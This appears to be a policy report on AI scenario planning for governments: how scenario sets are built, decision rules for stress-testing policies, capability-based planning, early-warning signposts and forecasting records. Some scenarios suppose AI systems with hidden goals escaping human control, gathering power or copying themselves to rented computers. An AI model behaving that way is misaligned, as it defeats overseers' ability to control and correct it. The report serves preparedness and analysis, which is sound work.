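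The set has a clear advantage over a random choice of five because it includes two pairs of scenarios with the same AI capability. Officials can compare Slow Burn with Open Frontier, or Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, to see how other variables change the outcome. No other scenario matches Take-Off's capability, so if a policy fails there, officials can't easily tell whether the cause is extremely capable AI, the system's hidden goals or the arms race. Adding a scenario with equally capable but secure AI would help separate these causes.

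### The Centre for Future Generations' reduction from 512 to ten

The Centre for Future Generations uses nine yes-or-no variables, which form 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Staff looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The Centre published four of these exclusions with its reasons, but each has a problem.

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Problem |
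|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable method of alignment | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Every remaining future without automated research has a solution to alignment |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China, and no safety agreement | A front-runner and a narrow lead can't exist together | The rule also removes futures in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead |
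| Powerful open-weight models, and insufficient safeguards | Open models without large-scale misuse are less relevant to policy | The rule removes the futures in which misuse is most likely |
| An escalating US–China race, and no automated AI research | Governments wouldn't race without very rapid gains | Governments might race because they wrongly expect such gains |

The second rule has this effect because an American developer that is behind its best Chinese rival also counts as less than a year ahead. A European government would want to consider a future in which China leads, but the rule removes every such future that doesn't include a treaty.

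The exclusion of open-weight models seems to contradict the Centre's explanation for it. The Centre wanted to keep futures in which people misuse these models and drop those in which they don't, but the published pair of values does roughly the opposite. The reversal is only approximate because the variable covers safeguards on closed models and biological design tools, so it doesn't show whether people misuse open models. The Centre probably listed the wrong value, since one of its final narratives describes hackers using an open model after a research group has removed its safeguards.

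The deliberate exclusion is more worrying than the slip. The Centre dropped the scenario of open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. An official who uses the set to decide whether to restrict open models will therefore see their dangers more clearly than the case for leaving them unrestricted.

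Together, the four published rules leave 210 combinations. Correcting the Centre's error in the value for safeguards would not change this total, so counting the combinations would not reveal the error. Staff then grouped these combinations into about ten narratives by asking whether a change in one variable would alter the story enough to matter for decisions. This step involved much more selection than the consistency rules did, and it is harder to check. The Centre reports that it had no fixed number of narratives in mind but wanted no more than ten.

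Comments from 20 outside experts changed the narratives further. For example, the Arms Race scenario originally ended in open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the Centre wrote both endings. The result was five scenarios that each divide in two.

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stops improving much but becomes cheap, useful and widely available. | A breakthrough spreads through open models and causes a wave of cyberattacks. |
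| Big AI | AI agents bring economic growth at the expense of human workers. | A few companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. |
| Diplomacy | After a serious incident, AI develops slowly under control. | Competition revives after the incident and developers start to scale up again. |
| Arms Race | An invasion of Taiwan leads to war. | Rival blocs settle into a lasting standoff. |
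| Take-off | AI systems escape human control and gather power. | Advanced development spreads to more developers and countries. |

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* reduces nine variables to two for its readers. It arranges the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is led by one dominant actor or several competing ones. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these axes are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

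The axes are a convenient guide, but they don't show why a scenario's endings differ. Both endings of Plateau follow the same story until 2027, when the leading company completes an enormous training run. In one ending the new system is only slightly better, and in the other it is good enough to revive enthusiasm for AI. An official who saw only "gradual progress" on the chart would miss that the result of this training run determines whether the future is fairly pleasant or brings a wave of cybercrime.

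### Kilian and colleagues' reduction from 15 million to four

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, counted the combinations of their 14 variables by giving four of them four values each and the other ten three:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

These counts add up to 46 values, and the results table also lists 46, but the paper reports 47. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because there are too many scenarios to examine either way.

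Kilian and colleagues asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums about AI alignment to rate how likely each value was and how strongly it would affect international security. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood but only 42 for impact, which many people found harder to judge.

The researchers then combined the values in pairs and averaged each pair's ratings. For instance, respondents rated AGI 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive takeoff 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair scored about 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. After the researchers removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 remained. Forty-six values form only 1,035 different pairs, so the total probably includes some pairs twice.

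Kilian and colleagues used *k-means clustering* to sort the pairs into four groups, then wrote a scenario for each group. In this method, the user chooses the number of groups and a program places a centre for each. The program then assigns every pair to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups barely change.

| Scenario | Arrival of advanced AI | Main features |
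|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | After about 2062 | Countries turn inwards, AI is less capable and criminals misuse it. |
| Accelerating Change | About 2042–2062 | Large companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt. |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | About 2042–2062 | Many connected AI systems develop abilities that nobody planned. |
| Emergence | Before about 2042 | An arms race outside the West produces a sudden, centralised takeoff. |

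The averages don't measure whether two values can occur together, although the method looks more objective than a vote. If two independent events have probabilities of 51% and 55%, the average is 53%, but the chance of both is about 28%. If two events exclude each other, the chance of both is zero, whatever the average of their probabilities.

Clustering can't fix this, because it groups pairs that have similar scores. Respondents' ratings for "countries turn inwards" and "the Asia-Pacific region leads" average 0.63 for impact and about 0.52 for likelihood. Those scores are almost the same as the ones for AGI with a competitive takeoff, though the two pairs have no obvious connection. Grouping by score also explains why the four scenarios run in order from low impact to high. Kilian and colleagues notice some odd combinations, such as good safety standards in a world of intense competition,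 and see them as a source of unusual scenarios. They may be right that these are worth exploring, but most of the coherence in the final stories must come from the people who wrote them.

Katzke adds that the scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, which soon looked dated. Only one of the four scenarios has advanced AI arriving within 20 years of the survey, whereas three of the five British scenarios have AI able to do most remote work by 2030. A government that had planned around the 2022 clusters would have considered the most urgent futures only in their most extreme form.

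### Checking a small set for gaps

Analysts have to use judgement to reduce thousands of combinations to five, but they can check what they have left out. One simple method is to list every combination of extreme values for each pair of variables and mark those that appear in at least one scenario. The six British variables form 15 pairs, each with four combinations of low and high values, for a total of 60. If scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 4 and 5 as high, the 2026 scenarios contain 34 of the 60.

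Some of the 26 missing pairs may be impossible or unimportant, but leaving out others needs an explanation. Examples are highly capable AI that is also secure, and large job losses during close international cooperation. The second pair would matter to a finance ministry because cooperating governments could agree on how to tax AI companies and fund support for displaced workers.

A small set of scenarios can cover every pair of values. Software testers, who also face too many combinations of settings, know that six well-chosen tests can include every pair for up to ten two-valued variables. Six scenarios could therefore contain all 60 of the British pairs if every pair were plausible. They would still miss some interactions among three variables, and a scenario chosen only to fill gaps might make a poor story. But an analyst choosing between two equally good stories could reasonably take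 the one that adds more missing pairs.

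## Testing policies against the scenarios

A stress test is easiest to read as a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each scenario. Each cell shows how well the policy would do in that scenario. One policy is seldom best in every scenario, so officials need a *decision rule* for choosing between policies.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a government expects AI to put some people out of work and is considering three policies. Policy A pays for two-year retraining courses. Policy B offers short courses and a few months of income support. Policy C is a permanent insurance scheme that replaces most of a lost wage. The scenarios combine two variables, the speed of AI progress and the scale of job losses. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

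| | 1. Slow progress, few job losses | 2. Slow progress, many job losses | 3. Fast progress, few job losses | 4. Fast progress, many job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Long courses** | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| **B. Short courses and support** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **C. Insurance** | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Long courses work well if AI progresses slowly, but if it progresses quickly, the skills are out of date before the students finish. Insurance is worth the money when jobs keep changing or disappearing, but not when people can easily retrain.

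Officials could choose the policy with the highest average score, the one with the highest score in its worst scenario, or the one whose largest *regret* is smallest. A policy's regret in a scenario is the difference between its score and the best policy's score in that scenario. In scenario 4 the best policy scores 8 and B scores 4, so the regret from choosing B is 4.

| | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
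|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 4.75 | **4** | **4** |
| C | **5.5** | 3 | 5 |

C ranks first by the average and B by the other two rules. Each rule has a weakness that officials should know about before using it.

The average treats every scenario as equally likely, even if the analysts refused to give probabilities. It also changes when somebody adds a near-copy of a scenario. If analysts split scenario 1 into two versions with the same scores, A's average rises to 5.2 and C's falls to 5, so A ranks first. The two overlapping British scenarios from 2023 could have had this effect.

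Near-copies don't affect the worst-case rule, but it uses only each policy's worst score. It ranks a policy that scores 4 everywhere above one that scores 3 once and 10 in every other scenario. Regret uses more of the table, but it depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds policy D, a huge emergency fund that nobody wants and that scores 1, 1, 1 and 10. B's largest regret rises to 6 while C's stays at 5, so C becomes the choice.

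Officials who distrust exact probabilities can still ask how likely fast progress would have to be to change their choice. If few and many job losses are equally likely at either speed, A has the best average when the chance of fast progress is below 40%, and C does when it is above 40%. Two experts who put the chance at 50% and 90% could therefore both choose C.

If the analysts drop scenario 4 because they think a fast-growing economy would always create enough new jobs, the averages become 5.7 for A, 5 for B and 4.7 for C. A goes from the worst average to the best, although B still wins under the other two rules. Leaving out a variable can have an even larger effect and can decide which policy wins before any are scored. If the analysts never considered speed and assumed slow progress, only the first two scenarios would remain, and A would win under all three rules.

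The US government used 15 national planning scenarios to work out which capabilities the country needed for emergencies. Twelve of the scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

### The Canadian workshop

Policymakers can also use scenarios without scores, by asking what each future would require of them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that took this approach in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

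The framework had three variables: how much AI capabilities grow by 2030 (five values), whether people can control the systems (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). The organisers kept five of the 30 combinations, mostly extreme ones that they thought governments neglected. One was superintelligence under human control, which they considered highly unlikely by 2030 but included because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

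| Scenario | Some of the participants' recommendations |
|---|---|
| **AI Stall.** Capabilities barely improve, but use spreads widely. | Assess the effects on jobs. Share more information between security services and companies. |
| **Precarious Precipice.** AI is very capable but still short of human level in a few key abilities. | License the development of AI. Report incidents in the way that aviation does. |
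| **Hypercompetition.** Two or more developers control superintelligence. | Agree in advance on how governments might nationalise AI companies. Keep channels open between rival powers. |
| **Hyperpower.** One developer controls the only superintelligence. | Write emergency plans. Create international bodies to govern it. |
| **Rogue ASI.** Nobody can control superintelligence. | Prepare isolated computer networks and stockpiles, but above all prevent this future through international agreements. |

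The participants discussed American and Chinese versions of Hyperpower separately and reacted to them quite differently. Some called sole Chinese control the worst thing that could happen, and several noted that the United States was Canada's ally. Yet they identified nuclear confrontation as the main risk in the American version, because a rival might attack before the gap in power became too large. Which country led was not one of the three variables, but it clearly affected the recommendations.

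Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which mainly matter in one. Whistleblower protection is a no regrets action, and the ability to stop anyone from building superintelligence is a necessary bet. They want governments to start on both as soon as possible, because a bet that takes years to prepare would be useless if work on it began only in a sudden crisis.

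Some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall, the list includes removing regulations that slow the adoption of AI. For Precarious Precipice, it includes international limits on overall adoption, if they prove necessary. A government can prepare for both but can't fully carry out both. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the cost of acting now as relatively modest but don't estimate it. A government with a limited budget would need something like the scored table to decide which bets to pay for first.

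### Intelligence Rising

A table gives a policy a fixed score in each scenario, but other governments and companies may respond to the policy in ways that change its effect. The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* allows for these responses. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

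A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and decides which AI research to pursue. The teams commit to their choices before seeing the other teams' choices, and they can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its political, military and cyber power. If a team deploys AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

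The facilitators noticed several patterns:

- Companies usually developed AI faster than governments could regulate it. A score for global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
- Teams very often stole AI models or research secrets, so a lead could disappear near the end of the game.
- A team that was about to lose the race often attacked the leader.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and teams often broke the agreements they did make.
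- No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game.

The broken agreements show what a game adds. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each one whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. An official who had given "sign a treaty" a high score in an arms-race scenario would learn that the score depended on verification.

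The first pattern is weaker evidence, because the designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The finding about delay is harder to dismiss, since many players knew about AI risks and had the option available. Still, the game has victory conditions, and players who deploy a dangerous system don't suffer the consequences.

The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to do so. Their portrayal of the Chinese government as careful about safety is therefore weak evidence of how the real one would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also did not compare games that differed in only one policy, so the lessons are mainly useful for finding ways a policy could fail. In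 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into AI regulation. It might suit policy tests better, but the paper leaves out the games that used it.

### Stress tests in the British government

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, though its foreword gives no example of a policy that changed as a result. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI, which resembles dropping columns from the table above and could favour policies that depend on very capable systems.

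The office also recommends a procedure for using the 2026 set, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A team first asks how it would meet its objectives in each scenario and what would become easier or harder. It then looks for where its plan fails and for changes that would help in several scenarios, separating those it can make itself from those that need others' cooperation. The team also considers how people in other countries would view each scenario and what it should monitor.

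One of the recommended questions is whether the team's proposal makes a scenario more likely. The average and the other two rules can't be used to answer this, because they treat the scenarios as fixed. A subsidy for companies that replace staff with AI might score well in a future with many job losses partly because it helped cause them. The procedure does not include a decision rule, so a department that finds its plan works in three scenarios and fails in two has to rely on judgement.

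People can also test the scenarios before using them to test a policy. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a project for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in which 45 members of the public spent about 13.5 hours discussing AI in areas such as healthcare, transport and education. The researchers then had another group refine and test the draft scenarios so that employers and employees could contribute. This gives people outside government a chance to object to a scenario's assumptions before they influence policy.

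### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues object that scenarios such as the British ones describe possible worlds but leave out what a government must be able to do in them. For instance, a scenario might describe an AI system that copies itself to rented computers. Officials would still need to know who would detect the copy, which agency would be in charge and whether that agency could legally order the computers shut down.

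They also doubt that governments should prepare mainly for the most likely threats. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what worries people about advanced AI.

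Their alternative adapts capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use. It has four steps.

1. Build a library of scenarios. The team chose four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. It used three yes-or-no variables for each kind, which give eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each one. The library has 28 scenarios, though the paper also gives the number as 29.
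2. List capabilities as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". The team listed 65.
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether the government would need it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
4. Choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it.

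The team used five rules.

| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly, at only a financial or operational cost |
| No substitute | helps at least partly, and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | meets the "no substitute" condition in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

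None of these calculates regret as the earlier example does. They also leave out cost, so a capability that costs £10 million can get the same result as one that costs £10 billion.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. Coordination is useful in many crises but seldom enough to end one, so under the "decisive only" rule, mobilising institutions counted in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), compared with about nine (32%) for containing deployed AI systems.

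If most rules give similar rankings, a government could start preparing before its ministers agree on how cautious to be. The pilot is weak evidence that they do, partly because four of its five rules set the same minimum for effectiveness. The fifth has a higher minimum and gave a noticeably different ranking.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. A government that paid for only the six top-ranked capabilities might therefore still be unable to respond. For such crises, scoring whole packages of capabilities would make more sense than ranking them one by one. The biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, so gradual improvements would be more useful there.

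The pilot also measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those that a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could supply more of the capabilities needed.

Mengesha and colleagues treat these numbers as tentative, with good reason. Covering every capability in every scenario would mean rating 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs, each on several criteria. When two possible scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the more severe one, which probably makes capabilities for extreme crises look more necessary. The team also compared its library with the five British scenarios and judged that every crisis in the library could happen in at least two of them, though the library fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

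Some of the advice would be worth following even if the ratings changed. For example, it would cost a government little to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

### Signposts and canaries

The capability method shows what a government should be able to do, but not when it should start paying for a capability it needs in only some futures. Signposts help with the timing. In the earlier example, a government could begin with short courses and commit to introducing the insurance scheme if progress turned out to be fast. But a signpost that gives six months' warning comes too late if the scheme takes two years to set up.

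*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early signposts, called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones that AI would have to reach before a particular event could happen, then connect them in a causal diagram. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck that progress has to pass through.

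The questions put to researchers matter as much as the diagram. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly what would lead to human-level AI, because they don't learn that from their everyday work. Researchers do know the limitations of the methods they use, and overcoming each limitation can serve as a milestone.

One of their illustrations concerns voter manipulation. People who run online influence campaigns might report that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language ability would then be a bottleneck, and experts could map the advances needed to remove it. Chatbots have become far more convincing since 2021, so a government that had adopted this canary would have been warned about what campaigns could do. It would still have needed other evidence on whether campaigns were using chatbots this way and whether voters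 were persuaded.

The second illustration uses interviews with 25 experts about what AI lacked compared with an average adult. It produced three candidate canaries:

- representing the separate parts of a situation in a way that lets the system recombine them;
- storing knowledge flexibly and updating it;
- reasoning about things that are not directly visible, such as another person's intentions.

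Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the map demonstrates the method and is not an expert consensus. The candidate signposts are also too vague to trigger a policy, since two officials could disagree about whether the same system's memory was "flexible". A usable signpost needs a measurement and a threshold, such as a doubling time below four months.

The method could also backfire, because a good map of what AI still lacks is useful to people who want to build it faster. If the map is wrong, it might direct attention to the wrong research. Cremer and Whittlestone still prefer a structured estimate to the informal ones that officials would otherwise use. They also want canaries to prompt public debate, so that the people a technology will affect have time to influence it.

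They suggest setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary, since missing an important milestone is worse than watching a few unimportant ones. This is sensible for monitoring but less so for expensive policies. A false alarm that leads to a permanent insurance scheme could waste billions, far more than one that leads to extra research. The government in the example could therefore draft the insurance law when an early, unreliable signpost appears, and wait for stronger evidence before collecting contributions.

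## Evidence on whether scenarios improve judgement and decisions

Stress tests are worthwhile only if officials judge better with scenarios than without them. Few researchers have tested this. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all of them with students.

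### Experiments with students

In the earliest of the three, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for *confidence ranges*. A student might estimate that a company's market share in five years will be between 20% and 24%. People usually make such ranges too narrow, which is a sign of overconfidence. After working with scenarios, the students widened their ranges.

The study had no comparison group, so the students may have become more cautious just by thinking about the question for longer. A wider range also isn't always better, since a range from 0% to 100% can never be wrong but is uninformative. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker found that people who had to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges instead, because they didn't believe their own reasons.

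Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a comparison group and got the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. The MBA students knew their subject better, which may explain why the results differed.

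The third experiment concerned *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager may accept a plan that "saves 400 of 1,000 jobs" and reject one that "loses 600". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but this measure relied on the students' ratings of their own decisions.

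### Experiments with transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested working experts on real decisions in workshops at a US state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency. Company executives, government planners and others judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, the experts gave a recommendation and a level of confidence three times: before seeing any scenario, after a session on one randomly assigned scenario, and after hearing how every group had judged the investments.

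By the end, experts at the transport department had revised 55% of their judgements, and those at the port about 70%, but their overall confidence hardly changed. At the port, the average went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Confidence also stayed about the same in Brundage's small AI workshop. Scenarios don't seem to reduce experts' overconfidence, at least after one day.

A single scenario did shift experts' judgements towards the investments that were useful in it. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 31% for investments that were wasteful in the scenario. Part of this may be a wish to be consistent, because the experts had just voted on which investments were useful. But a policy team that reads only one AI scenario should probably expect its judgements to shift towards the policies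 that suit that scenario.

Experts were also least likely to change the judgements they had been surest of, changing about 36% of those and roughly 70% or more of the others. Some of that gap comes from how change was measured, since someone who is already certain can't become more confident.

The third workshop offered four ways of investing, from funding specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure and choosing the projects later. The table shows how 27 experts divided their 351 recommendations.

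| Strategy | Before the scenarios | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

This is the most encouraging result for governments, which often want to avoid committing to one view of AI. It needs some caution because the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, and there was again no comparison group. The statistical tests also treated the 351 recommendations as separate observations, although each expert made about 13 of them. Flexibility also has a downside. If a port needs a new rail line in every scenario, keeping the money in reserve only delays it.

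None of these experiments shows that scenarios lead to better outcomes. Phadnis and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge the method by results alone, because so many other things affect how a 30-year investment turns out.

### Why detailed stories seem probable

Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to be true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

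At a conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second, although the second can't be more likely because it includes the first. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

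Scenario writers deliberately explain how one event causes the next. Suppose an AI scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before. Every step sounds convincing, but the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

Schoemaker saw a benefit in this, because managers tend to be too sure that the future will resemble the present, and a vivid story makes an unlikely future feel likely enough to prepare for. One bias would then offset the other. But the two biases may differ in size or affect different people. An official who had dismissed the idea of AI with hidden goals might take it more seriously after reading the British Take-Off scenario, while a colleague who already worried about it might start treating the story as a forecast.

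Reading several scenarios doesn't reliably improve judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming either a best case or a worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts. Logically, the opposite case should have made no difference, because it described another possible world. A team could reduce this effect by writing down what each AI scenario would mean for its policy before reading the next one.

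Bias can also enter while people build scenarios. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first received real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. A workshop on AI that opens with a talk from an AI company might produce quite different scenarios from one that opens with a talk from a sceptic.

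### Scenarios that organisations ignored

Good scenarios don't help if nobody uses them. Schoemaker and Phadnis favour scenario planning, but their *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025) describes several failures they know at first hand. Managers at a large American transport company developed scenarios for electric trucks but were reluctant to show them to the top executives because they felt too speculative. At a city water utility, most operational managers didn't know what to do with the scenarios they received, and when someone proposed a new exercise ten years later, few people wanted to take part.

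The same article also describes a success, in which a chemical producer identified as Alchemy tested its Asian supply chain plans against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, the projects that suited most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is close to what a stress test should achieve, but it is one company, and nobody knows what it would have done without the scenarios.

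Legally requiring organisations to do scenario analysis doesn't guarantee that they will use it seriously. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they had built their scenarios or how the scenarios had affected strategy, and only some identified a concrete change in investment or business model. A law that required AI developers or public bodies to publish scenario analyses could easily have the same result.

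Chermack and colleagues also summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a hand-picked team wrote three scenarios for a twenty-year strategy. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected them, partly because many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, though private companies now carry astronauts into orbit. The discussion still influenced the centre, which later took up the team's idea of connecting NASA with commercial and foreign partners. The lead researcher worked at NASA for over thirty years, which gave access to the details but also makes this an insider's account.

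The European Environment Agency collected 52 studies that evaluate scenario planning and still concluded that the subject needed more research and a broader evidence base.

### The record of AI forecasting

Forecasters can at least check their accuracy. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were *superforecasters*, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October and was held partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

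After months of discussion, AI experts and superforecasters had mostly failed to agree on the risk from AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

When the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

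| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same improvements in language models underlie all four errors, so the errors are not independent. The forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, since they expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the plants actually did.

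Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risk, so a government can't use these scores to decide whose warnings about 2100 to believe.

Mathematics has produced larger surprises since then. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the next Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, would be solved in September 2031. The median date for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was December 2059. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations for moving fluids, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, 33 years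 earlier than forecast.

Only 21 people made the forecasts for the individual problems, so those forecasts are weak evidence about forecasters in general. But specialists had little warning either. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had come any closer to solving the Riemann hypothesis.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecaster's skill. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) counts a solution to a major mathematical problem only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" such a problem. The Riemann proof,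 which a mathematician produced with an AI model, clearly meets LEAP's condition but may never meet Metaculus'.

Large expert surveys have the same difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Companies would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years seems too long if the machines are better at every task. Different wordings of the same question also changed the answers by ten to fifteen years.

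### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its 2026 scenarios is outside the scope of its work, and the Centre for Future Generations doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios either. In 2001, climate scientists argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities, after the IPCC published emissions scenarios without them.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* that policymakers can't decide how much to spend on avoiding a danger without some idea of how likely it is. If experts won't estimate the likelihood, users will do it themselves, with less knowledge. The IPCC's range for warming by 2100 was 1.4°C to 5.8°C, and users had no scientific basis for choosing how to spread probability across it. A user who considers every value equally likely would put the chance of more than 5°C at 18%, while one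 who assumes that the chance falls steadily from the middle of the range to zero at each end would put it at about 7%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what societies decide, and that nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count how often each decision occurs. Experts would only be guessing, and giving probabilities would hide how little they knew. People also react to forecasts, so if a high estimated probability of severe warming persuades governments to cut emissions, severe warming becomes less likely than estimated.

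Users of AI scenarios already assign their own probabilities to them, as Schneider predicted. When the British health department dropped two of the five scenarios, it in effect gave them a probability near zero. A reader who treats all five as equally likely gives a 60% chance to AI that can do most remote work by 2030, because three of them include it. Users of climate scenarios came to treat RCP8.5 as "business as usual" in much the same way.

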